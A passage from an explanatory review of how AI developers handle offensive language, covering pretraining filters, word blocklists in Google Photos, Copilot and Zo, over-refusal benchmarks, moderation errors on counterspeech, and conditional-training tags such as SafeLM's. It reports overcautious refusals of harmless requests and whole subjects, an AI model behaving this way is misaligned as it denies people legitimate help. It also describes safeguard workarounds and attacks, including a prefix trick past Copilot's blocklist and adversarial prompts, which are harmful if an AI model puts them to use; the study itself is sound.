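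Slurs fall on both sides of that distinction, because the habit of insulting people is a tendency but the meaning of a particular slur is a fact. For a rare slur, that fact may appear in very few documents. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering could keep a model from learning what an obscure slur means without making it any less able to produce abuse. The model then couldn't help the reader dictionary editors have in mind, who meets an unfamiliar word and needs to know that it is offensive. The experiments measured toxicity in general, so they don't show how much models learn about individual slurs.

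The same study suggests a partial remedy. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage supplied in the prompt, so a model that had never learned a slur might still explain it with the help of a dictionary entry. The model would first have to detect that it needed the entry.

### From small models to current ones

The experiments on toxicity used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. In the experiments on knowledge, which used models with up to 6.9 billion, filtering worked at every size tested. There is reason to doubt that the toxicity results will carry over unchanged to the much larger models people now use.

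One difference is the amount of training text. A tenth of Li and colleagues' training text is roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan. Beam's developers used 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text, which would contain as much abuse if only 0.04% of it were abusive. A filter that catches almost everything could therefore still leave a current model with more examples than Li and colleagues found ideal. It isn't known whether the share of abuse matters or the total amount. If the total matters, large models may already represent toxicity clearly, and adding more would not help.

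Entanglement may also be less of a problem in a large model. For N concepts in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

When a model has far more concepts than dimensions, the minimum overlap between concepts is close to 1/√M, where M is the number of dimensions. That gives 0.5 for a model with four dimensions, 0.03 for Li and colleagues' OLMo models, which have 1,024, and 0.008 for a model sixteen times as wide as those. Real models don't spread their concepts evenly, so their actual overlap is greater. But a wider model has more room to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, even if toxicity appears less often in its training data.

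The benefit of filtering may also shrink as models get larger. In Coalson and colleagues' results, the classifier filter reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation by 46% in a model with 160 million parameters, 42% at 410 million and 40% at a billion. The word list's effect declined similarly. Three small models trained on the same billion tokens are weak evidence of a trend, but these results give no reason to expect that filtering toxic text becomes more effective with scale, as filtering medical text did.

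Other researchers have confirmed parts of Li and colleagues' findings. Longpre and colleagues had already shown, using a different model and source of toxic text, that training on abuse improves detection. Maini and colleagues (2025), who built the SafeLM models, found that filtering out harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack, according to O'Brien and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models themselves and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones. These results support the general claim that deleting abuse doesn't by itself make a model safe. The evidence for the more specific claim, that a model trained on abuse is easier to correct, comes from the OLMo experiments, which used one forum as the source and two training runs for each mixture.

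Even if that claim holds for larger models, it only helps developers who make the correction and can keep it in place. Anyone who downloads an open-weight base model gets it uncorrected, and in Li and colleagues' experiment, the uncorrected model trained with 4chan text was more toxic on both tests than the one trained without it. They also added the posts unedited and without labeling them as abuse, so only the wording distinguished the toxic text from the rest of the training data.

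## Blocked words and refusals in deployed systems

Companies can also deal with offensive language in the finished product by blocking particular words or subjects or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Google, GitHub and Microsoft all chose blocking between 2015 and 2021, and each block also stopped harmless uses.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015 with software that labels the people, places and things in a user's pictures. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labeled photos of him and a friend "gorillas". In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blame the training data, which contained too few photos of Black people, and say Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature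 before its release.

Google apologized and stopped its Photos app from labeling anything a gorilla. An executive also promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces better and on words that need care in photos of people, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

Eight years later the block was still in place. The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images in Google's app and found the cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. The only primates the app recognized were lemurs. Apple's photo app behaved much the same way, except that a search for "gorilla" returned photos with the word printed in them, such as a picture of Gorilla Tape.

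"Gorilla" is not a slur, and it is demeaning only when the software applies it to a person. The fault therefore lay in how the software recognized people, and blocking the word did not correct that. Google says it has since diversified its image collections, but it never let users judge the result. Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a photo, responded to a picture of a gorilla by showing other pictures of gorillas without naming the animal. Google's software could apparently recognize gorillas by then, and the company was withholding the word.

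A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labeling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, also supported removing the label, "at least for a while". One can write their argument as a comparison. Let p be the chance that a "gorilla" label lands on a person, H the harm when it does, and B the benefit of a correct label. Blocking is then better if

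p × H > (1 − p) × B

If the software made this mistake once in a million labels, the harm of one mistake would have to be about a million times the benefit of one correct label to justify the block. The difference could be that large, because few people need help finding gorillas and the insult repeats a centuries-old racist comparison. Mitchell also points out that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion error will happen to someone.

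But p should fall as the software improves, so a block that was right in 2015 needs rechecking. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspected that by 2023 Google and Apple could already tell primates from people and kept the block to protect their reputations. Google Photos' Ask Photos feature now searches with the company's Gemini models (McHugh-Johnson, 2026, *9 fun questions to try asking Google Photos*), so the 2023 results may no longer hold.

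### Copilot's hidden list

GitHub's Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it came with a list of 1,170 blocked words. If one appeared in the programmer's text or in Copilot's suggestion, the programmer got no suggestion. NYU's *Banned* reports that the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms.

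Programmers could not read Copilot's list of blocked words because GitHub had stored it as hashes. A hash function turns a word into a code that is hard to reverse. Copilot could hash each word and check the result against the list, so the software did not need to contain the blocked words. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, adapted a password-cracking program to recover them. The program hashes one guess after another until a code matches.

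Dolan-Gavitt thought some words were on Copilot's blocklist to spare the company embarrassment rather than to protect users from offensive text. That would explain why the list includes "Israel", which isn't offensive in itself but which the model might follow with something that is. Blocking the word would also stop Copilot from helping a programmer who is typing a list of countries.

Users also complained about blocks on more ordinary words. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an undated thread on GitHub's discussion forum, a programmer reports that Copilot stopped in files containing "gender" or "sex". Another, who works in the fashion industry, objects that age and gender are a basic part of its data. One user suggests putting "x_" in front of a blocked word. This gets around the block for the same reason a respelled slur got past the C4 filter.

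Hashing the list kept a readable file of slurs off programmers' computers, but it also made mistaken blocks look like malfunctions. The first programmer reported the problem as a bug because the documentation didn't mention the block. By contrast, outsiders could work out what C4 was missing because Shutterstock's list was public.

Copilot still filters offensive content. GitHub's current *Application card* describes a system that scans both prompts and responses. It is unclear from the description whether the system uses a word list or a classifier, so "gender" may or may not still interrupt a suggestion. In the card, GitHub also warns that when Copilot helps describe a proposed change to a project, it may repeat offensive terms already in the proposal.

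### Zo and its forbidden subjects

Microsoft's chatbot Zo avoided whole subjects. Its predecessor, Tay, learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. In 2016 an organized group flooded Tay with racist messages, which it repeated, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo, released nine months later, would not discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

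A Quartz reporter chatted with Microsoft's chatbot Zo for more than a year, until July 2018, and found that certain words ended the conversation regardless of context. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* gives two pairs of examples. Zo answered "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and a question about what had happened, but answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in chatting about religion. It gave a friendly answer to a mention of church on Sunday but brushed off a mention of a song that had "played at my bar mitzvah", even though it was aimed at teenagers, who are more likely than most people to talk about bar mitzvahs.

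Nearly all the subjects Microsoft blocked in Zo were ones that Tay's attackers had exploited, according to Quartz. Those attackers had mostly targeted minorities, so blocks meant to prevent abuse of Jews and Muslims also stopped Zo from talking with them about their lives. Even with the blocks, Zo brought up the Quran in a July 2017 conversation about health care and called it violent.

More specifically, Tay failed because anyone could teach it something that it would then repeat to everybody. Pandorabots, a company that runs other chatbots, handles this by having a person approve whatever a bot retains beyond a single conversation. Its chief executive told Quartz that 4chan users had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots and failed. After Quartz asked Microsoft about the problem, Zo reacted less strongly to a few terms. When a user mentioned "Jews" or "Arabs", for instance, it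 would try to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. Microsoft shut Zo down in stages during 2019.

### How a learned refusal works

A word block stops every request that contains a listed word. A refusal is text the model generates because post-training made it a likely response to similar requests. Its probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1 and can change with any word in the request. In principle, such a model can respond sympathetically to a bullied Muslim teenager and refuse to help the bully, even if both requests contain the same listed word.

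Developers can also train a model's refusals to depend on who is asking. OpenAI says in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Trained refusals are less predictable than word lists. An engineer can add a word to a list in minutes, but changing a refusal takes more training, which may alter the model's answers to other requests, and the only way to find out is to test it. Users can also argue or trick a model out of a refusal, while arguing has no effect on a word list.

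Training doesn't always teach the model to consider the whole request. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts, showed that several leading models of the time refused safe requests containing words associated with danger. The paper attributes this to "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models had become too sensitive to particular words and phrases. One setup of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon or hammer in a tack, claiming that the questions were not meaningful. Such a model has in effect learned a list of blocked words, but nobody can read the list or delete an entry from it.

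### Measuring over-refusal

The usual measure is a simple fraction:

over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / harmless prompts asked

A model that answers everything would do well on a test that counts only refusals of safe prompts. *XSTest* therefore matches safe prompts with unsafe ones that use similar wording. For example, it might pair a question about blowing up a balloon with one about blowing up a building. A good model answers the first and refuses the second, while a model that reacts only to "blow up" treats both alike.

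*OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically, so it can test far more of them than people could write by hand. It counts a response as an over-refusal if the model declines when a safe and plausible answer exists. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and one from a shopkeeper who wants to know popular shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. A thief could ask the shopkeeper's question too, so the test's builders must decide which requests are harmless. If they judged fewer requests harmless, the same answers would produce a lower over-refusal rate.

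*XSTest* also tested changes to the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. These changes affected the models' behavior, but not reliably enough to guarantee safety without excessive refusals. The results are now dated, since the models tested are at least three years old.

In 2026 developers reported much less over-refusal on everyday subjects. Anthropic's system cards describe its models' test results. The July card for Claude Opus 5 puts the model's over-refusal rate on benign requests among the lowest of any recent model. The June card for Claude Fable 5 reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on requests about users' wellbeing, bias and matters covered by Anthropic's usage policy. These are the company's own tests, and a low overall rate doesn't show how often a model declines to explain a slur.

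Computer security and biology are different. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests in a coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic found that it also refused more legitimate ones. Outside evaluators found larger effects in Claude Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two sets of results:

- Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, take over on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions.
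- Vals AI, another evaluator, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Much of this blocking comes from classifiers that run separately from the model, as a word list does. Unlike a word list, they classify text by its meaning. In the card for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its security classifiers will block some benign uses, and calls this a deliberate safety margin while it works to make them more accurate. These classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still triggered more often than Opus 5's.

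Fable 5's restrictions on biology and hacking questions resembled Zo's forbidden subjects, but answers to those questions could help someone do serious damage, unlike a conversation about a bar mitzvah. And users still got an answer from the older model on many of the affected questions.

### When systems mistake a mention for a use

Moderation systems make a related error when someone repeats a hateful statement to object to it. Gligorić and colleagues tested this with counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate or misinformation. The replies shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words with the statements they answered. One reply repeats the claim that Jews are born greedy and explains that it comes from medieval stereotypes.

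The researchers gave hateful statements and expert-written replies to several classifiers and language models. An ideal system would flag every statement and no replies.

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxigen classifier | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
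| RoBERTa hate speech classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Perspective's toxicity score flagged one in five replies and missed more than a third of the hate speech. The language models did better on both measures. The samples were small, so differences of a few points between systems mean little, but every system flagged some replies from people arguing against hate.

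The errors also depended on which group the hate targeted. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people and 9.1% of those defending people of color, but only 1.2% of those defending women and 0.8% of those defending migrants. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the systems treat the mere mention of some groups as unacceptable. The harshness of the quoted language may also have differed between groups, which the comparison doesn't account for.

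Corrections of misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines were also misclassified as misinformation, especially when they contained words such as "mRNA" or "gene therapy". This happened less often to corrections that called the claim "fake" or "misleading" than to those that disagreed politely.

Quotation marks seemed to make GPT-4's errors more common, even though they are the standard sign of a mention. GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7.2% of those that didn't. The researchers had predicted this, because people tend to put quotation marks around the most severe language. The 28.6% figure is weak evidence, however, because it is consistent with two errors in seven replies. The rates for corrections of misinformation were based on more examples and differed in the same direction, at 25.0% with quotation marks and 9.8% without.

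To check why the models wrongly flagged some replies, Gligorić and colleagues asked them whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 misclassified 20.0% of the mentions of hate speech as uses. For hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misclassified in this way, compared with 4.5% of those it had classified correctly.

The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention through its prompt. They defined both terms, told the model that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, showed it examples of each, and asked it to reason step by step before answering.

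| Prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Corrections of misinformation wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Definition and instruction only | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Examples only | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Everything, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 4.2% |

The full prompt cut wrongful flags by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation, but it also caught slightly less real hate, 77.6% of the statements instead of 80.0%. It prevents about 73 wrongful flags per thousand replies and misses about 24 more hateful posts per thousand. On a platform with more than three hateful posts for each such reply, it would increase total errors. A moderator might still prefer it, since silencing someone defending the victims arguably does more harm than missing one more hateful post.

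Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that abusers could exploit the gentler rule by presenting their attacks as criticism. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the error rates describe models as of 2024. The method is still useful because it requires only a longer prompt and makes the policy on quoted hate explicit, whereas a classifier's policy is implicit in its training examples.

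### What developers' own rules allow

A user might ask a chatbot to define a slur, translate a sentence that contains one, transcribe a racist historical document, judge whether a comment is abusive, or write abuse. The first four requests only require the model to mention offensive language, while the last requires it to use that language against someone.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, makes roughly this distinction. Under the 2025 versions, a model should not generate hateful content aimed at protected groups, such as racial or religious ones, but it may translate, analyze or critically discuss hateful text that the user supplies. That allows the translation, the transcription and the comment, and a definition fits under critical discussion. The distinction doesn't settle whether a definition should print the slur in full. Dictionary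 publishers handle that question by hiding some definitions until the reader clicks to see them.

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of absolute prohibitions, which covers matters such as mass-casualty weapons and sexual material involving children but not offensive language. For everything else, the model should weigh the likely harm of an answer against benefits such as education and creative work, so the constitution has no specific rule for any of the four requests that only mention a slur. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from promoting discrimination against protected groups, which would cover the request for racist abuse.

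OpenAI's rule makes the result easier for a user to predict, while Anthropic's approach can better accommodate unforeseen cases, such as a novelist writing a convincing bigoted character. Both depend on the model recognizing when a slur is mentioned rather than used. Both also govern only the model, so a separate filter that looks for slurs can still block a translation that the model was right to provide.

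### When to block and when to warn

Hard blocks are most defensible when a system might apply a demeaning word to a person who did not ask to be labeled. A warning next to the "gorilla" label on Alciné's photo would not have made it less insulting. Google also needed an immediate fix, and retraining the software on a better set of photos would have taken much longer than switching off a label.

Companies also block words to protect their reputations. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that no one wants to be "the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone awry", and doubted that regulation was the main motive, except perhaps in the sense that companies want to avoid it. Concern about reputation is reasonable, but it encourages blocks that are too broad, because the public notices an offensive answer, while a programmer whose assistant stops responding at "gender" mostly just loses some time.

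Children are a stronger reason for caution, because a company can't assume that a young user will know how to handle a slur. These stricter rules don't have to apply to adults. OpenAI included tests based on teen-specific safety standards for the first time in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. But a young audience doesn't justify every block, as Zo's replies about bar mitzvahs and bullying show.

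When a user asks what a slur means, a chatbot can define it and note that it is offensive, as a dictionary would. Likewise, a photo app could return photos of gorillas when a user searches for them, but leave out any in which it also detects a person.

Labels that inform readers have better evidence behind them than warnings meant to prepare readers for distress. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined experiments on trigger warnings and similar notices and found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand, did not reduce their distress at the material itself, and had no effect on how well they understood it. Findings on whether people avoided the material were mixed. A review by Martel and Rand (2023) found that warning labels on false posts generally make readers less likely to believe and share them. A usage label is more like these labels than like a trigger warning, since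 it gives the reader a fact about the word. Neither review covered labels on slurs, so the comparison supports the dictionaries' approach only indirectly.

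## Tagging toxic passages in the training text

Developers can also put a warning into the training text. In conditional training, they tag passages as good or bad before pretraining, and the model learns to write both kinds. Once the model is in use, they put the good tag in front of each answer, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that tag in training. The tag resembles a usage label, but it describes a whole passage.

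### What a tag changes

A model trained on untagged text learns an average over everything in its corpus. For a given opening, the probability of the next word is

p(word) = p(bad) × p(word | bad) + p(good) × p(word | good)

where p(bad) and p(good) are the shares of toxic and harmless passages among those with that opening. Suppose 10% of the passages containing "called her neighbor a" are toxic, and a slur comes next in 30% of them. Suppose it also comes next in 1% of the harmless passages, mostly in news reports. An untagged model learns to give the slur a probability of 3.9%. A tagged model learns the two cases separately, giving the slur 1% after a good tag and 30% after a bad one. It trains on the same sentences as the untagged model, so it can still learn what the slur means.

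Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared conditional training with filtering and several other methods. They took 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and scored every sentence with the Detoxify classifier. They put a good tag before sentences that scored below a chosen level of toxicity and a bad tag before the others, leaving a random 1% untagged. Tagging each sentence worked substantially better than tagging whole documents. A single document tag would label a long article entirely good or bad, even if only one quotation in it were abusive.

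The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and used each to generate 4,096 short texts without a prompt. Detoxify gave the ordinary model's texts an average toxicity of 0.0141 and the tagged model's 0.0011, about a thirteenth as much. The filtered model had the second-lowest score. The tagged model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the filtered model was worse, even though the researchers had repeated the remaining documents to make up for the deleted ones.

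Tags worked best when the model saw them throughout training. Korbak and colleagues also trained models without tags for the first 50% or 90% of training, then added tags for the rest. Those models wrote more toxic text than the one trained with tags from the start, and the gap was wider when the tags came later.

Adversarial prompts could still elicit offensive replies from the model trained on tagged text. Another language model wrote the prompts over ten rounds, using earlier successful prompts as examples. The tagged model's replies were up to about ten times less toxic than the ordinary model's, but their toxicity was still rising after the tenth round.

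The researchers used Detoxify both to label the training text and to score the results, so the experiment shows only that the model learned toxicity as Detoxify measures it, including its mistakes. The models were also tiny. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of a post about the paper, *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, asked whether the results would change for models with billions of parameters, and the researchers replied that they weren't sure. Google later tagged a fraction of the training data for PaLM 2, a much larger model, and Korbak and colleagues describe the results on toxicity as good.

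### Tags in plain English

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) tested tags on models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. They split their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each one with Perspective. They treated samples scoring 0.5 or more as toxic (4.14% of the total) and those scoring below 0.1 as harmless (35%). The toxic share was highest in a collection of books (18%) and a collection of stories (11%).

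The researchers tried two tagging methods, MEDA and INST. MEDA puts "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before harmless ones. INST uses a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post". Neither method changes samples that score between the two thresholds. The researchers also left a tenth of the toxic samples untagged, so that the model would train on toxic text both with and without a tag. For comparison, they trained a filtered model, replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same.

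They measured toxicity as Gehman and colleagues had, by counting the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation. Across four models with 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced this figure by an average of 17%, MEDA by 54% and INST by 61%. The tagged models achieved these reductions only when the prompt included the harmless tag. The table shows the reductions for the models trained on the most text.

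| Model size | Filtering | INST, no tag in the prompt | INST, harmless tag in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters | 16.0% | 5.4% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 16.5% | 9.2% | 63.5% |
| 8.3 billion | 19.6% | 13.4% | 69.5% |

Without the tag in the prompt, INST reduced toxicity less than filtering did at every model size. Most of its benefit therefore comes from using the tag to ask for harmless text, and a developer who trains with tags but leaves them out of prompts would have done better to filter.

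The filter in this comparison was mild. When Prabhumoye and colleagues lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 for a small model, the reduction in toxicity rose from 18.5% to 36.8%. INST with its tag still achieved a much larger reduction on the same model, 59.3%.

Simple tags worked better than precise ones. A version of MEDA that gave each sample's score to two decimal places reduced toxicity by only 7%. The researchers don't explain why, but a model would see far fewer examples of each score than of a tag with only two values. Tagging more of the harmless text helped too. In one small model, INST reduced toxicity by 27% when the researchers tagged 11% of the harmless samples, and by 60% when they tagged 90%.

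### Did tags help the models recognize abuse?

Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested their models on four detection tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive or an intentional insult. They gave each model 32 worked examples in the prompt and measured how reliably it ranked offensive texts above others, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

The smaller models barely beat guessing, with average scores between 50.0 and 53.8 before any tagging or filtering. INST improved them by 1.3% and filtering by 2.5%, differences too small to mean much when scores are so close to chance. The largest model's scores are more informative: 54.7 with ordinary training, 61.0 with filtering and 61.7 with INST. Tagged toxic text therefore taught it hardly more about abuse than replacing the text did.

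This appears to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that stricter filters made models worse at detecting abuse, but the experiments differed. Longpre's team fine-tuned its models on labeled abuse before testing them, and its filtered corpora were smaller, while NVIDIA's team replaced what it removed. When NVIDIA's team deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, a small model's detection score fell by 8%, but that model was probably scoring close to chance anyway.

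### One classifier as author and judge

Perspective produced the labels for MEDA and INST and also scored the models' output, so a tagged model, like a filtered one, could improve its score by avoiding harmless text that Perspective wrongly rates as toxic. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend the scoring by citing earlier work in which Perspective's scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings. But Welbl and colleagues found that people judged most of the high-scoring passages from strongly detoxified models to be harmless, so the agreement may be weaker for the detoxified models being compared here.

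The labels may also have been less accurate than they appear. If Perspective's 501-character limit already applied when NVIDIA's team used the service, each label reflected only the first few sentences of a 2,000-token sample.

An example in the paper shows how a model can become less useful by avoiding text that Perspective rates as toxic. The prompt describes a woman's search for "facts", in skeptical quotation marks, and begins to report her assertion about all African Americans. The ordinary model completes it with a racist claim about laziness. The INST model, given its harmless tag, writes that African Americans in Philadelphia have been treated as equals in voting. This is less offensive, but the ordinary model's text was reporting the racist claim, not endorsing it, and the writer apparently distrusts the woman who made it. A model that avoids such sentences would be poorly suited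 to summarizing a news story about prejudice.

### The results when another team tried it

Li and colleagues, whose main experiment added 4chan posts to the training text, also tried MEDA and INST on their own billion-parameter model. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on clean, untagged text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the loss on ordinary web text.

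| Method | Toxigen | Gehman's openings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| MEDA | 22.02 | 28.32 | 2.71 |
| INST | 18.99 | 30.09 | 2.73 |

INST more than halved toxicity on Toxigen but reduced it by only 3% on Gehman and colleagues' openings, where NVIDIA's team had obtained its large reductions. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a clean corpus such as C4 contains too few toxic passages for the model to learn the contrast well. The version of MEDA that Li and colleagues describe adds Perspective's actual score, which had worked poorly for NVIDIA's team, so this may also have weakened MEDA's results.

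The re-test helps fill a gap in the original experiment, which never gave the harmless sentence to an untagged model. A model might become less toxic simply because the prompt asks it to be. In Li and colleagues' results, a polite instruction lowered the untagged model's Toxigen score to 32.12, but INST's score was much lower, at 18.99, so training with tags reduced toxicity further there. On the other openings, the instruction and INST were about equally ineffective.

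In this test, tagging also raised loss from 2.60 to 2.73, which means about 14% higher perplexity, whereas NVIDIA's team reported a rise of less than 1% for one of its models. Li and colleagues argue that the added strings distort the language the model learns.

### SafeLM and its warning tag

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tags with several other changes to the training text in SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They were concerned with harassment and discrimination but also with fraud, malware and physical harm. Their classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and they treated the levels differently:

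- A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context about why the material was sensitive.
- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why.
- A language model then turned those conversations into articles resembling educational web pages, which the researchers call moral education.

Rewriting a passage keeps its subject in the corpus but can remove details that serve as evidence. In one example, the original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and the caption notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and a child about a "very difficult and sad picture". The part of it printed in the paper leaves out the date, the city and the souvenir trade. A dictionary editor studying how people wrote about lynching would find the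 original far more useful.

Tagging leaves the original wording in place. For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues inserted a tag marking potentially unsafe content at random positions in harmful text, and never in safe text. The tags amounted to 5% of the text's length, so a harmful passage of 1,000 tokens contains about 50 of them. The team also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% worked best.

The random positions have a purpose. The model learns to predict the tag as it would any other token, so its probability of writing the tag next becomes an estimate of how dangerous the text is. For a passage that contains no tags yet, a well-trained model should give roughly

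p(tag comes next) = 0.05 × p(the passage is harmful | the text so far)

SafeLM can use this estimate while it writes, through a procedure called SafeBeam. The model develops several candidate answers at once. At each step, the program checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and keeps the most fluent of the rest. Repeating this check at every token takes more computing than Korbak and colleagues' method, in which the developer asks for good text only at the start.

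### What each change contributed

Maini and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, nearly all attacks failed, however the models had been pretrained. Differences appeared when the researchers trained the models a little further on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Nothing in GSM8K encourages harm, but the model with ordinary pretraining became nearly four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate after this fine-tuning, as the researchers added one change at a time.

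| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

Training on only the safest pages made the model easier to attack. The researchers suggest that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Deletion on this scale removes far more than abuse, since it excludes even pages that the classifiers scored as only slightly risky.

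The tags' share of the last improvement, from 20% to about 8%, is unknown because SafeBeam may also have contributed to it. The researchers report results with and without SafeBeam elsewhere in the paper, but they don't state which setting produced the 8%.

Maini and colleagues also tested whether a developer could wait until post-training to add the tag. A model with standard pretraining and tagged fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, almost four times SafeLM's, and they conclude that the tag has to come early. But the comparison model apparently also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. Relative to the appropriate starting rates, tagging lowered the rate by about 9 points in post-training (from 38.8%) and about 12 points in pretraining (from 20.0%), so the advantage of tagging early is much smaller than the gap between the two models.

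The changes did little harm to general ability. Before the tags were added, the model with all the other changes averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw text.

### When to start

In January 2026, much of the same team returned to the question of timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models of SafeLM's size on 600 billion tokens. Three models received the rewritten pages, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and saw only safe text until then. A fourth saw only safe text throughout.

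The best time to begin the changes depended on how the model would generate its answers. With SafeBeam, the models were generally safest when the changes began at the start of training. With ordinary decoding, in which the program picks among the most likely next tokens, models did best when the changes began after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary decoding, consistent with the earlier result.

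Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that this link gets stronger the longer the model trains with the tag. For ordinary decoding, they think a model may benefit from learning language and facts before it trains on the safety material. Both explanations are guesses. Starting earlier also adds more rewritten text and more refusals, so timing and quantity changed together, although models trained on more of this material weren't consistently safer.

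This study separates the tag's effect from SafeBeam's better than the SafeLM paper does. The researchers also trained models without tags and used probes to measure how clearly each model's activations distinguished safe from harmful text. Models trained with tags from the beginning distinguished them most clearly. Since a probe doesn't involve SafeBeam, the tag itself must have changed how the model represents harmful text. But this didn't make the model safest under ordinary decoding, so the clearer representation seems to help mainly when something uses it.

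Even with SafeBeam, introducing the safety material at the start of training wasn't always best. In attacks using strings of characters optimized to make the models comply, the SafeBeam models that got this material after 20% or 60% of training resisted much better than the one that got it from the start. A developer would have to decide which attacks matter most before choosing when to introduce the material.

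### Users who ask for the bad text

A model trained on tagged text still learns to produce toxic text, and the tag can make that text easier to get. In the example at the start of this section, the bad tag raises the probability of the slur from 3.9% to 30%. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who puts the toxic tag in the prompt will get toxic text, and respond only that this isn't the intended use.

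A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good tag to every request and strip out any bad tag that a user types. Once the company releases the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can supply the bad tag or switch off SafeBeam, just as they could remove an output filter.

How much a toxic tag helps a user get harmful text from a model depends on what the tag covers. A model trained without tags already writes abuse readily if the prompt begins with abuse, so the tag gives a determined user little extra. Instructions for making a weapon are different because they depend on facts that a user may have no other way to get. Tagging would leave those facts in the model, while O'Brien and colleagues showed that deletion can keep them out. A developer of an open-weight model could reasonably delete weapons instructions and tag insults.

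### Refusals of harmless requests

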